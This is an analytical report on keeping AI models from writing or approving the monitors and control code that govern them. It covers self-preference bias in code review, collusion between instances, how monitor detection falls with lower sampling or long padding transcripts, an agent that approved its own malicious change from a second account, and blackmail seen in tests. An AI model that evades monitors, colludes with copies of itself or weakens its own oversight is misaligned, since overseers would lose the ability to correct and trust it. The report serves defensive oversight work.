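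In one test, models wrote patches for real software problems and then rated how likely the patches were to be correct. In a new conversation, a model gave a working patch a higher rating than a broken one about 99% of the time. That fell to 92% when the model rated the patch in a follow-up message, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in one reply. Ratings rose most for the broken patches. In another setting, this bias made a monitor five times as likely to approve a patch in which the model had obeyed unsafe instructions planted in the code.

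Moving the work to a fresh instance with a new context largely removes this effect, and Khullar and colleagues describe the failures as relatively easy to avoid this way. The bias seems to come from how the conversation is structured, because explicitly telling a model that it wrote the patch typically moved its ratings by less than half a point out of ten. Giving the model more room to reason did not consistently help.

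A model should not approve a change in the same session in which it wrote the change, and this precaution is easy to take. But a new session removes only the leniency. A model that can't detect a certain kind of flaw won't detect it in a new session either. The 99% figure also comes from patches whose faults ordinary tests could already find.

The same experiments show how a laboratory could miss this problem. When monitors rated code written by other models, the follow-up format scored 99% too. A laboratory that tested its monitor on a fixed set of other models' code would see nothing wrong, and would then deploy a monitor that does noticeably worse when rating its own code.

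The ten models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, so the effect may have changed since then. Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 for a related bias and found effectively no preference for its own outputs, while the older Sonnet 4.5 showed a modest preference in ambiguous cases. That test told the models they were grading their own work, a cue that had little effect in Khullar and colleagues' study, so it provides little evidence about the bias that appears when a model grades its work later in the same conversation.

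### Shared aims

Some of the same failures would look like collusion from outside, because a reviewer that is lenient toward its own code produces the same approvals as one that is covering for a copy of itself. Khullar and colleagues sensibly conclude that ruling out deliberate scheming doesn't rule out such failures, and that finding them isn't strong evidence of scheming.

Whether a second instance shares a harmful aim depends on the kind of aim. In its April assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic distinguishes coherent misalignment, where a model has roughly the same bad aim in most situations, from context-dependent misalignment, where the aim appears only under certain conditions. Every instance shares a coherent aim, so a second instance adds no independent check. The two wouldn't need to communicate to coordinate, since each could work out what the other would want.

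If a model pursues a bad aim only in some contexts, a second instance of it might behave well. Anthropic says that models that rarely misbehave can help supervise others, provided their failures are independent. That condition is quite hard to meet in code review, because the reviewer reads what the builder wrote. If unusual text in a file triggered the builder's bad behaviour, the reviewer may see the same text in the pull request.

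Anthropic uses Claude models extensively to grade and monitor other Claude models, so it has looked for collusion between them. Staff spent tens of hours reading transcripts from the most important settings. They chose a substantial minority of these transcripts at random, by keyword search, or by other methods that don't rely on a model's scores. They found no signs of tampering and few cases where the graders had missed something important.

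Anthropic ran honeypots, which are staged scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. The model acted as a monitor and had a chance to overlook bad behaviour by another instance of itself. Neither Opus 4.6 nor Mythos Preview did anything concerning in these tests.

Anthropic acknowledges that the honeypot samples were small and that a model generated the Mythos Preview scenarios, which were probably not very realistic. The sample size matters because a monitor that let misconduct pass one time in ten would still have about a 4% chance of a clean record over 30 scenarios. Other Claude models did most of the grading, with Opus 4.5 grading Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.6 grading Mythos Preview. Anthropic also said in February that it had manually read only a small handful of transcripts from SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a hidden task unnoticed.

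These checks make crude, habitual collusion unlikely. They are much weaker against an aim that appears rarely, or one held by a model that can tell a staged scenario from a real one. Having another company's model regrade the honeypots would be an easy improvement, since an older Claude model is not an ideal judge of whether Claude models cover for each other.

### The five candidates

The table applies this to the five kinds of reviewer a laboratory might use when a model has written a change to control code. The entries are judgements, because the experiments above measured only some of these pairings.

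| Candidate | Shares the builder's blind spots? | Shares its aims? | Reasonable role |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Another instance of the same model | Nearly all | Yes, if the aim is coherent | Catching slips, from a fresh session |
| An earlier version | Probably most | Quite possibly, unless the aim is new | First review |
| A differently trained model from the same laboratory | Many | Possibly, through shared data and methods | First review |
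| Another company's model | Many | Less likely | Second opinion that can block a change |
| A human | Unknown, probably fewer | Unlikely | Independent approval |

Another instance of the same model is worth using to check for bugs. Models don't produce the same output every time, so a second attempt will catch some mistakes, but the second instance shouldn't count as an independent party.

An earlier version of a model is less independent of it than it looks. Early in its training, Opus 4.6 learned from transcripts of earlier Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones in the same way. Anthropic thinks Opus 4.6 has no dangerous aims partly because it closely resembles Opus 4.5, which had shown no warning signs in wide use. This is a fair argument about aims, but the more a laboratory relies on it, the less it can claim that the older model would catch what the newer one misses.

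Still, an earlier version has the advantage of lacking any bad aim that first appeared during the newest model's training. It also has a weakness that grows with the gap between the two models. Kim and colleagues found that a judge underrates models more accurate than itself, because it marks answers as wrong when it can't produce the right one itself. An old reviewer may therefore reject good changes from a new model often enough that staff start ignoring it.

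Training a different model at the same laboratory probably provides less independence than it seems to. Sharing a company only slightly increases the overlap in models' errors, but most of that overlap exists even between models from different companies. The main risk of shared aims comes from the laboratory's own mistakes. For example, a faulty training environment may teach every model trained on it to get around permission checks.

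Another company's model avoids that problem, which makes it the best of the four kinds of model for this purpose, but it doesn't avoid every shared source of bad behaviour. Anthropic believes that the blackmail its models have sometimes attempted in tests came from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Other companies pretrain on similar text. The laboratory would also have to show its control code, including the monitor's weak points, to a competitor's service. It could avoid this by running an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, on its own machines.

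Humans are the only candidates who are clearly not copies or relatives of the builder model. They can be careless or hurried, and their limits as reviewers are serious and need separate treatment, but a person has no obvious reason to want a monitor to fail so that a model can act unchecked. It is less clear how much people's blind spots differ from models'. Models learn to program largely from human code, and Knight and Leveson's students shared many errors. Goel and colleagues cite work in which image classifiers trained on more data made mistakes more like people's.

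Human reviewers can also easily lose their independence. In February, Anthropic required a person to review every change to its shared codebases, and a Claude model reviewed the same changes but could not block them. This pairing makes sense if the person forms a view first. If the person reads Claude's verdict and then skims the code, or asks the builder model to explain the change, the two reviews become more likely to fail on the same changes. The record would still show a human approval, even though *r* could be close to 1.

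A human who reads the code before seeing any model's opinion is the best choice for the independent party, with another company's model as a second check. Models from the same laboratory can review the code first, which would save the human from dealing with many ordinary bugs.

### When the overseen model changes

All of this assumes that everyone knows which model the code governs. Laboratories replace their models every few months, so the answer keeps changing.

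Suppose model A writes a monitor in March for model B, which is still in training. A rule that bars each model from working on its own control code permits this, because A is the builder and B is the overseen model. In April, B becomes the default model in the laboratory's internal coding tool. A week later, an engineer asks the tool to fix a bug in the monitor, so B is now changing the code that governs it. Nobody decided to allow this, and the engineer may not have noticed that the default had changed.

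The March step has its own risk, which is that A could leave a gap in the monitor it builds. Anthropic includes code backdoors that help future misaligned models among its six pathways to harm, but planting one deliberately would require A to have goals that depend on what B can do. An accidental gap seems more likely. If B learned partly from A's transcripts, the two probably have similar bad habits, and A's monitor may miss behaviour that neither model would flag as a problem.

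In the April step, B should count as the overseen model from the first time anyone at the laboratory uses any version of it for real work, including versions from partway through training. Waiting until public release would be too late, because Anthropic deploys its models internally before it releases them, and the most severe incidents it saw with Mythos Preview involved earlier versions that staff were already using extensively.

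A strict rule would treat two models as one party whenever one started from the other's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or learned from its transcripts. This is the safest reading of independence, but it would make Opus 4.6 and many of its predecessors a single party. For any work that needed two parties, the company would have to use humans or other companies' models as the second.

A laboratory could reasonably adopt a looser rule that lets an earlier model write code that will govern its successor, as long as an independent party reviews that code before the successor's first internal use. Staff would need provenance records showing which model wrote each part of the tier 1 files. They would also have to deal with work that is unfinished on the changeover date. If B opened a pull request on the monitor during a trial and nobody has merged it, someone else should take it over.

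The same check applies when a laboratory upgrades a monitor's model. Anthropic, for example, moved one of its monitors from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8. If staff also use Opus 4.8 as an agent, the monitor now reads the work of other instances of the same model, and the upgrade has replaced an earlier version with the least independent of the five candidates.

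## Choosing what the model may not do

Once a laboratory has listed its control code and established who counts as independent of the overseen model, it has to decide what that model may not do with the listed files. It could bar the model only from approving changes, or go as far as hiding the code from it. Stricter rules aren't always safer, because each makes the laboratory depend more on something else, such as its staff's time, a weaker model or the code staying secret.

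### Five rules, from weakest to strongest

The weakest rule is the approval bar, which lets the overseen model write changes to its own control code but requires someone else to approve them. This helps most with ordinary mistakes, since a fresh reader notices errors that the author has stopped seeing. It also prevents the model from weakening its own controls without approval. It mostly misses bias that shows only across many changes and sabotage too subtle for a reviewer to notice.

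The approval bar works only if the approver really is another party. ai.rud.is describes a July 2026 test in which the UK AI Security Institute gave models live internet access with their normal safeguards off. One agent proposed a real bug fix to an outside software project, hid malicious code inside it, and approved the change from a second account it controlled, so a casual reader of the record would have seen two names. The approver also needs time. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), having a person approve each decision is the strongest and slowest form of human oversight, and it turns into rubber-stamping when there is too much to approve.

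A laboratory can limit the model's choices with a specification rule. A person writes down what the code must do, another party writes the tests, and the overseen model writes only the code. This protects well against error and partly against bias and sabotage, provided that the model can't see or edit the tests. The model still decides whatever the specification doesn't mention. Suppose the specification for a monitor lists the behaviour to flag but doesn't cover a transcript that takes too long to process. The model has to choose whether the monitor retries the transcript or skips it, and no test fails if the monitor skips it. The rule therefore needs a nearly complete specification, which is hard to write, as Ron and colleagues' experiment showed.

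The authorship bar requires a different model or a person to write the controls for the overseen model. This stops the overseen model from sabotaging its own controls through their code or building its own leanings into them. It doesn't prevent errors by the new author, who may make more of them because the overseen model is often the laboratory's newest and best programmer. A builder model from the same laboratory may also share some of the overseen model's leanings. The rule requires a second capable model and reliable records of which model wrote what.

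A stricter version lets only humans write control code. This keeps every model's aims and biases out of the code, but humans still make mistakes, and they can be worse than a good model at long, repetitive changes. The rule also needs a definition of "human-written", because at a company where Claude writes more than 80% of merged code, an engineer might well ask a model for a draft and retype it. A workable definition is that a model wrote a line if the wording came from the model, whoever typed it.

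The strictest rule is a reading bar, which forbids the overseen model even to see the code. It guards against sabotage by denying the model the knowledge it would need to get past a monitor. The bar does little to prevent error, and it stops the laboratory from using the model to review the code, which might have uncovered bugs. It also assumes that the laboratory can keep this knowledge from a model that searches its codebase every day and may train on its documents.

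Anthropic removed the details of its monitor's known weaknesses from the public version of its April assessment to keep them out of search results and future training data. When staff asked Mythos Preview to guess the most important weaknesses, it didn't name them.

One test provides some evidence on how much the secrecy matters. A staff member of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, spent three weeks trying to get attacks past Anthropic's monitor. The monitor caught almost none of the attacks that used the best human strategy. A model also wrote 15 groups of attacks, knowing more about that strategy for some groups than for others, and the monitor caught 14 of the groups. So knowing the weakness may not have been enough for models of that period to exploit it, although the group that got through could have been the one for which the model knew the most.

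Barring a model from reading its sandbox's configuration would probably be a mistake, because a sandbox ought to hold against a model that knows exactly how it works. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to have the model under test inspect the configuration for weaknesses and then try to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access. A monitor with known gaps can't meet the same standard, so it needs to stay secret until someone closes the gaps.

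### Approval against authorship

Most of the practical disagreement is about whether the approval bar is enough, or whether a laboratory needs the authorship bar as well.

The argument for barring the model only from approving changes is that a good reviewer will catch any problem the author introduces. A model's motives can affect the control only through the text of the pull request, and the reviewer can see all of that text, so it shouldn't matter who wrote it.

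The argument against this is that an author also chooses the design and the defaults, and a reviewer rarely sees what the author left out. One example is the flag, reported by The Next Web, that switched off Anthropic's biological classifiers and their logging. A reviewer could have confirmed that the flag did what its internal users needed. But it lacked a limit on where it could apply and a log that stayed on, and a list of changed lines doesn't show what is missing. People leave gaps like this too, so the example is stronger evidence of a weakness in review than of a weakness in models.

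A hypothetical change shows how well each prohibition works. A laboratory's monitor reads a random 25% of the exchanges in which its agents take an action, and the finance team wants to spend less on it. The overseen model opens a pull request that lowers the rate to 10%. In the description, the model writes that this cuts the monitor's running cost by about 60%, and that the monitor will still read at least one exchange in 65% of typical ten-action tasks.

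Both statements are true, and a reviewer can check them in a minute. But the second doesn't show how often the monitor will see a harmful action, which is what the laboratory wants to know. That depends on where in the task the action comes. Each exchange normally includes the record of the task so far, so the monitor can see an early action in any later exchange it reads, but it has only one chance to see the last action. The sampling formula used earlier for Anthropic's monitor gives the chances below, with *n* counting only the exchanges that contain the harmful action.

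| Position of the harmful action in a ten-action task | Chance of seeing it at 25% | Chance of seeing it at 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 94% | 65% |
| Eighth | 58% | 27% |
| Last | 25% | 10% |
| Average over all ten positions | 72% | 41% |

The figure in the description is for the most favourable position. On average, the monitor's chance of seeing a harmful action falls from 72% to 41%.

Even these figures are too generous, because a monitor can read an action and fail to flag it. On one set of difficult cases, Anthropic's monitor caught 87%. That fell to 63% when testers put a very long harmless transcript before the harmful part, and to 32% when they put one on each side. Anthropic considers the last figure less relevant to its own system, because it runs the monitor many times on each transcript. Lowering the sampling rate would mean fewer runs, which would also weaken Anthropic's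 reason for discounting the 32% figure. A reviewer looking at one changed number would have to know the monitor's test results very well to think of this.

The author's pull request also doesn't mention two other designs. The monitor could read only the last exchange of each ten-action task, which is the same number of exchanges as a 10% sample. What it read would then include every action, but the last exchanges are the longest and take the most computation to process, and early actions would be hard to spot in them. Alternatively, the laboratory could keep the 25% rate for agents with access to sensitive systems and lower it for the rest.

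If the approval bar were the only restriction, this change would quite likely go through. The reviewer starts from the author's figure, and people tend to stay close to a figure they have seen. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a 2019 experiment in which Green and Chen gave participants pretrial case files, with or without an algorithm's risk score. Participants anchored on the score, and it did not make their decisions more accurate.

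The authorship bar is of limited help here. It would remove any bias the model has toward lighter monitoring, but an engineer under the same pressure to save money could easily write the same line with the same description. The engineer might also have taken the 10% figure from an analysis by the overseen model, and then the model would still have made the decision. Anthropic says its staff know to expect certain common mistakes from Mythos Preview, including errors that make a safety measure look less promising than it is. An authorship bar on control code should therefore cover the analysis that recommends a change as well as the change itself.

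The specification rule does best on this example. Before anyone edits the rate, one person writes that the monitor must still flag at least 60% of harmful actions planted evenly through ten-action tasks, and another party prepares the transcripts. The 10% rate then fails, whoever proposed it, because the monitor would see only about 41% of the planted actions. The cheaper designs might fail too, and the finance team would learn that the saving reduces safety by more than the laboratory will accept.

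Critics of the approval bar are right that reviewers miss omissions, but changing the author doesn't supply what is missing. An independent requirement can supply it, at least for omissions that someone thought to test. The authorship bar is worth having when nobody knows in advance what to test, as with a completely new monitor, because the author's choices matter most then. It also adds almost no work for a change like this one, since a person can type one number.

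### What laboratories say they do

Anthropic's published practice is closest to an approval bar. In its April assessment, the company wrote that before code enters shared codebases, people review the large majority of nontrivial code used directly in model development or infrastructure, but only some research code. If the filters behind a monitor are part of the research code, they may get less review than an ordinary infrastructure change.

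Anthropic requires a second employee to approve each request for access to model weights and other sensitive resources. It also gives Mythos Preview no permission to manage access controls. This restricts what the model can do directly, but leaves open whether it may draft an access rule for a person to put in place. Anthropic adds that such limits can't by themselves rule out any of the six pathways to harm it considers, because the model has the opportunity to perform most of the actions involved.

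None of the blocking controls that Anthropic listed in April bars a model from writing the oversight that governs it. Its 31 August post describes automated review of infrastructure changes before they merge, which is also a check on approval rather than authorship. Anthropic is known to use its models to work on oversight. Opus 4.6 debugged its own evaluation tools, and staff use Mythos Preview on deployment safeguards.

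Claude also has norms about oversight, which *Constitutional adapters* (2026) lists. Claude should avoid influencing its own training, or adjusting its own behaviour or values, in ways that an appropriate principal (someone whose instructions the model acts on) hasn't approved. It should not collude with other copies of Claude or undermine people's ability to correct it or shut it down. These norms don't bar Claude from helping to build its own oversight, because an engineer who asks Claude to repair a monitor has presumably approved the work. They also depend on the model's good behaviour, whereas separation of duties is supposed to work without it.

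Anthropic's own risk analysis gives a reason for a stricter rule. It lists tampering with the second stage of the monitoring pipeline, along with theft of model weights, as an attack that could do great damage quickly. Monitoring after the fact may detect either one too late. The weights already have a two-person rule, so changes to the second-stage filters should have at least that much protection.

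The evidence on OpenAI and Google comes from outside the companies and concerns their agents more than their rules. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a pilot assessment of the agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the finding that those agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without people knowing. It therefore matters who can edit the monitors at all four companies, but the finding doesn't establish whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind bars a model from writing its own control code.

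### Proposals for structural separation

Several recent proposals would build separation into a system's design. They differ mainly in how far from the model they put the judge.

*ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for managing the documents that AI agents consult, such as a company's purchasing policy. Each person or agent is a viewer, editor or reviewer, nobody may approve a version they wrote, and agents can use only published versions. The ban on approving one's own work would transfer easily to control code, because a monitor's instructions are also a document that a model reads. The paper's experiments tested whether agents find the right version of a document, so they provide no evidence that separate approval catches more mistakes.

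*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) separates the roles of proposing an action, deciding on it and carrying it out, so that no component can "on its own, turn an error into an act". People write the policies that machines apply. For control code, that would mean people write at least the rules and thresholds, though a model could still write the program that applies them.

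Sawaf (2026), in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, goes much further. He argues that judging, like refereeing or licensing, is no longer judging when the judge is the party being judged. On this view, a football team that officiates its own match isn't refereeing at all. He applies the argument to the company as well as the model. Even if Anthropic's staff wrote every line of a monitor by hand, the arrangement would fail his test, because the company that profits from the model would also run the check. He proposes a judgement layer that connects to the AI system while it runs but sits structurally outside it, with its decisions open to inspection.

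Sawaf is persuasive about authority, since a company can always overrule its own safety staff, but less so about detection. A monitor can catch harmful actions even if it doesn't count as "governance", and he grants that internal safety work produces measurable improvements against contained harms. His test also allows only a pass or a fail, so it can't help a laboratory choose between two imperfect rules. The code for the outside layer would quite possibly be written with help from a model made by the company under judgement, so an outside body would need its own rule barring such models from writing it.

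### The case for letting a trusted model take part

Other researchers think keeping models out of this work solves the wrong problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers AI models that build, defend and test software. It accepts that when models only certify one another, their checks lose the independence that makes them worthwhile. But it argues that a company can restore much of that independence by using different kinds of model and, above all, deterministic checks, which are ordinary programs that give the same answer every time. The company would have to measure the independence rather than assume it. People would keep authority over the system's purpose, responsibility for its actions, and the power to stop it.

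Anthropic increasingly uses Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in its own sandboxes. A laboratory that refused such help might end up with worse controls, because the overseen model may be the only one good enough to find certain flaws.

Much of this is compatible with barring the overseen model from writing its own oversight, because the model can report a flaw and a different party can write the fix. The disagreement is over whether the model should ever write the fix itself, which depends on how strong the evidence of its trustworthiness could be.

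Some of that evidence is about ability. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends that companies assess the capabilities and trustworthiness of AI models that partly implement their safety controls. Its questions about AI monitors include what fraction of known bad behaviour they flag and how often they raise false alarms. A laboratory could measure both rates before and after the overseen model edits a monitor, using transcripts the model has never seen.

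Evidence about whether a model is inclined to weaken a control is much harder to get. A laboratory could give the model many chances to do so and count how often it takes one. If the true rate were one in a thousand, the model would still have a 37% chance of completing 1,000 trials without weakening a control. Ruling out a rate that high with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and the result holds only if the model behaves in the trials as it would in real work.

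Audits can miss things too. Anthropic deliberately trained a model to put bugs into code only after it had worked across several sessions with the same memory file. The company's alignment audit, which had succeeded in all its earlier exercises of this kind, did not detect the problem, but the company's monitoring did. This seems the strongest reason against letting a model that has passed an audit write its own monitor, because the monitor catches cases the audit misses.

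Anthropic's August argument for trusting its models starts from the claim that they are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the company concedes many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. He thinks the claim is probably true for now but points out that the evidence comes from evaluations, which a model might recognise. This kind of trust depends on what a model can't do, so a laboratory would have to establish it again for every more capable model.

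A laboratory that wanted to extend trust gradually, as *The AAM/5C Model* recommends, could start with control code whose failures are obvious. If a model breaks the program that formats alerts, staff notice the same day and fix it, but they may never find out if it weakens a filter. The laboratory could let an overseen model edit the formatting program once the model had a good record on planted tests. No comparable record yet exists that would justify letting it write the filter.

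### A rule for each tier

The worked example suggests splitting the tier 1 files, which directly set what a model may do and what its monitors see, into short settings and longer programs. People can write the settings with almost no effort. A different model can write the programs to a human specification, and another party can write the tests. The overseen model may report problems in any of these files.

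Models may generally write Tier 2, the supporting code, with one exception: the overseen model should not write training examples for a classifier that will govern it. Anthropic says that its reviews are usually less strict for data that trains monitors. A skewed set of examples could also leave a gap that planted transcripts don't reveal.

| Files | Who may write them | Who must approve | May the overseen model read them? |
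| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tier 1: sampling rates, alert thresholds, alert routing, code owners file | Humans only | A second person | No |
| Tier 1: agent permissions and sandbox rules | Humans only | A second person | Yes, in a supervised search for weaknesses |
| Tier 1: monitor instructions, second-stage filters, scoring code for release tests | Humans, or a different model working to a human specification, with tests from another party | A person who wrote neither the code nor the tests | No |
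| Tier 2: training examples for classifiers | Humans, or any model except the overseen one | A person, after the transcript test | No |
| Tier 2: shared libraries and build scripts | Anyone, including the overseen model | A person approves each new pinned version, after the transcript test | Yes |
| Tier 3: everything else | Anyone, including the overseen model | Ordinary code review | Yes |

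## Enforcing the rule in the code pipeline

Anyone can ignore a table of permissions, so a laboratory has to enforce it by building the rules into its pipeline, the series of steps that takes a change from a proposal to the running system.

The second-stage filters discard most of a monitor's flags before researchers see them. For example, failed software installations might keep setting off false alarms, and an engineer might want a filter that discards those flags. The filters are tier 1 programs, so the overseen model is not allowed to read or write them. The engineer writes a specification, a colleague writes the tests, and a different model, the builder, writes the code.

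### From proposal to approval

The builder needs its own account. If it works through the engineer's account, it can do anything the engineer can, including approving other people's changes, and the codebase will list the engineer as the author of its work. With separate accounts, the laboratory can let the builder propose changes to the filter folder but not approve or merge them. It can also block the overseen model's account from opening the folder. Each human account should belong to one employee, and no agent should be able to create or use one. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, an agent used a second account to approve its own malicious change.

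The builder now opens a pull request. Automated tests would normally run next, but they would run code that no person has read. The code-hosting service GitHub doesn't run automated jobs on changes by its own coding agent, Copilot, until a person clicks a button. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, this is because those jobs can have access to passwords and other secrets. Administrators can now turn this step off to get test results faster, as GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains, but it is worth keeping for control code.

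At this point the pipeline should start a provenance record showing who or what wrote, approved and released the change. For the filter, the record would contain the builder's exact version, the names of the engineer who prompted it and whoever wrote the tests, and a link to the session log. SLSA's *Source*, part of an open specification for protecting software against tampering, requires code-hosting systems to produce such records when each change is made, so that nobody has to reconstruct them later. It leaves the format to each system, so a laboratory has to add its own field for the model's version. The pipeline needs the exact version because a model used as the builder in March may be one of the overseen models by April.

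GitHub then asks the folder's code owners for a review. An administrator has to turn on a separate setting to require their approval, and even then approval from any one of the listed owners is enough. GitHub's *About code owners* also recommends assigning an owner to the code owners file itself. GitHub reads that file from the branch the change would merge into, so a pull request that removes the safety team as an owner doesn't take effect until the safety team has reviewed it.

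The code owners file can fail quietly, though. GitHub skips any line with invalid syntax and assigns no owner if the named team doesn't exist or lacks permission to edit the code. When two lines cover the same file, GitHub uses the later one, so a general rule near the bottom can override a specific one above it. In each case the safety team's name is still in the file, but the folder's page shows no owner or the wrong one. A short daily script that looks up the owner of every tier 1 file would catch these faults.

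### Who may not approve

When an engineer asks Copilot for a change on GitHub, the engineer's own approval doesn't count toward the required number, so someone else must also approve it. *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks*, from GitHub's owner Microsoft, says this ensures an independent review before the merge. The rule is stricter than a ban on authors approving their own work, because it also applies to the engineer when the model wrote the code. This makes sense because the engineer chose what to ask for and probably wants the result merged.

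GitHub has been less strict about approval by models. On 1 September, it announced that a Copilot approval can count toward the required number of approvals (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The feature is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. Five days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's reviews to pull requests from automated accounts, including those from Copilot's own agent. If an administrator turned on both features, one instance of Copilot might approve another's work. A laboratory should leave Copilot approvals off for tier 1 folders. An auditor could spot mistakes by looking for merged changes to those folders whose only approval came from an automated account.

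Counting such approvals creates a further problem, because a pull request can change the instructions for its own review. GitHub notes that Copilot takes its reviewing instructions from the branch that contains the proposed change, so that people can try out new instructions before merging them. The pipeline can block any tier 1 change that edits both the reviewer's instructions and the code.

SLSA is more specific than GitHub about whose agreement counts. At level 4, the highest level of its source requirements, two "trusted persons" must agree to every change to a protected branch, and SLSA defines a trusted person as a human. The person who submits a change may be one of the two, but a change submitted by a model needs two human reviewers. SLSA doesn't exclude the person who prompted the model, so the engineer in the filter example could be one of those reviewers. To satisfy GitHub's rule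 as well, the engineer would sign off on the builder's code, and a code owner who had no part in producing it would approve it.

SLSA lets an organisation permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from review. One of its examples is Dependabot, a program that proposes newer versions of software libraries. This exemption would be a mistake for tier 1 files, because Dependabot could then change pinned versions without review.

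Several of NIST's controls require dual authorisation, NIST's name for the two-person rule, and two are especially relevant here. The first, in myctrl.tools' *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization*, requires two qualified people to approve and implement each change, both with the skill to judge whether it correctly implements what the organisation approved. The second, in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, applies to powerful commands. A laboratory needs both, because with only the first, an administrator could switch off a monitor by typing a command, without opening a pull request. NIST also suggests rotating the people involved to make collusion harder. The August 2025 update to NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) changed neither control.

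### The release check

After the merge, a build system produces the program that will run. *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes how Google handled this step as of May 2024 for Borg, the system that runs its services. The build happens in a locked-down environment that the employees requesting it can't alter. The build produces a signed certificate listing the source code, libraries and settings that went into the program, along with the program's hash. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and it changes if even one character of the file changes.

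Before Borg starts a program, it checks the certificate against the service's policy, even if the person asking has permission to release software. The check also covers settings, so an engineer can't add a command-line flag at launch without review. A flag like the one that switched off Anthropic's biological classifiers would at least need a second person's approval under this rule.

A laboratory could adapt the idea to control code as follows.

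```
function release_check(build):
    record = provenance record matching hash(build.program, build.settings)
    if record is missing or lacks the build system's valid signature:
        return REFUSE

    for each tier 1 change between the running version and this build:
        if the author field is blank or names a barred author:
            return REFUSE
        approvals   = unused human approvals whose hash matches the changed files
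        people      = human authors + approvers
        independent = approvers - authors - prompter - test authors
        if count(people) < 2 or independent contains no code owner:
            return REFUSE

    mark these approvals as used
    return ALLOW
```

The filter passes if the engineer signs off and a code owner who did not work on it approves. It fails if the code owner also wrote the tests, or if the builder has become an overseen model since writing the code. To catch the second case, the check has to look up the barred authors at release instead of relying on a list made when the pull request opened.

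A release check can't detect problems that arise later. Google therefore repeats its check on running programs at least once a day and alerts the owners of any that no longer meet their policy. Repeating the check on a monitor would detect if the running program's hash didn't match any approved build, perhaps because someone had edited it directly on the machine.

The release check is control code too, and Google treats a change to a release-check policy as a code change that needs review. No model should have access to the key that signs the records, since it could then produce a valid record for anything.

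Google's services can have looser policies if they lack access to sensitive data, and the company uses other controls where human review before release fits poorly, including for experimental machine-learning code. Much of an AI laboratory's codebase could count as experimental machine-learning code. A monitor's filters may well start as a researcher's experiment, so a file's tier should decide which policy applies, whatever team it came from.

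### Approving exact content, once

An approval should apply only to the text that the approver read. Suppose the code owner approves the filter on Monday and the builder tidies up its code on Tuesday. If Monday's approval still counts, the laboratory will release lines that nobody has approved. An auditor would see that the last edit came after the last approval.

SLSA deals with this by requiring approval of the final revision, including anything added during the review. It also limits each approval to one context, such as one branch of one codebase. The filter might be harmless on a test system where installations fail all day, but harmful where a failed installation could be the first sign of an agent trying to get around its permissions. Copying it from one system to the other requires a new review. GitHub also withdraws a Copilot approval when someone adds to the pull request, and says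 it treats human approvals the same way.

Tying approval to a hash makes the rule exact. *L3M* (Eisenach, George et al., 2026) describes a system built at Amazon for running AI agents, in which an agent may edit a file of build instructions but only a human can approve it. The approval is a hash of the text the human read, so any later edit cancels it automatically. This is sometimes annoying, since even correcting a spelling mistake in a comment cancels the approval, but it means a hurried engineer can't wrongly decide that an edit is too minor to review again.

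The pipeline should also accept each approval only once. Suppose the new filter discards real warnings and the team replaces it. The faulty version still has a valid signature and an approval that matches its content. If approvals were reusable, someone could release it again, by accident or on purpose, and every record would look correct. The only visible sign would be that the running version is older than the latest approved one. Single-use approvals make returning to the old version a new change that somebody has to approve.

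### A test of four separated roles

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tests these ideas on the individual actions of an AI agent, such as deleting a file or running a command. Jing's system has four separate roles. A planner drafts an action, and a policy gate, an ordinary program with 17 rules, allows it, denies it or refers it to a human. An executor checks the approval again before carrying out the action, and an auditor reviews the log on a schedule. The agent can't edit the gate, the rules or the log.

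Jing wrote 313 test cases: 54 legitimate tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 attempts to get a forbidden action past the rules by expressing it differently, 31 attempts to alter or misuse an approval, and 32 cases in which part of the system is broken. Jing then compared eight versions of the system, from no protection to the full design running inside an operating-system sandbox.

The main result is how often attempts to get past the rules succeeded. Five of the 122 attempts could not have run on any version, which leaves 117. Of these, 98.3% succeeded with no protection, 43.6% with a simple gate that checked the text of each command, and 30.8% with the full design but no sandbox. Adding the sandbox cut the rate to 7.7%, stopping 27 of the 36 attempts that had got past everything else. Much of the final gain therefore comes from the sandbox, which limits what any program can access,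 regardless of who proposed or approved the action.

The 7.7% also comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran a subset of the attempts against the real sandbox, 5 out of 66 took effect, or 7.6%. The rates are close, but the five attempts that worked were different from the ones the simulation had predicted, so the match is at least partly luck. One of the five deleted a file outside the permitted area without any error message.

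However, the full system wrongly denied 6 of 54 legitimate tasks (11.1%). With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 22%. The simulation had originally denied 11, but Jing found that five of these only read files, which the real sandbox would have allowed. The gate wrongly denied none. The sandbox blocked the remaining six because it permitted work in fewer places than the gate did, and a laboratory could avoid some of these denials by making the two boundaries match.

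The full system also let through 23% of the openly dangerous operations. Jing assumes an agent might be able to approve its own request, so it counts a request for human approval as permission. An attentive human would probably lower the 23% rate.

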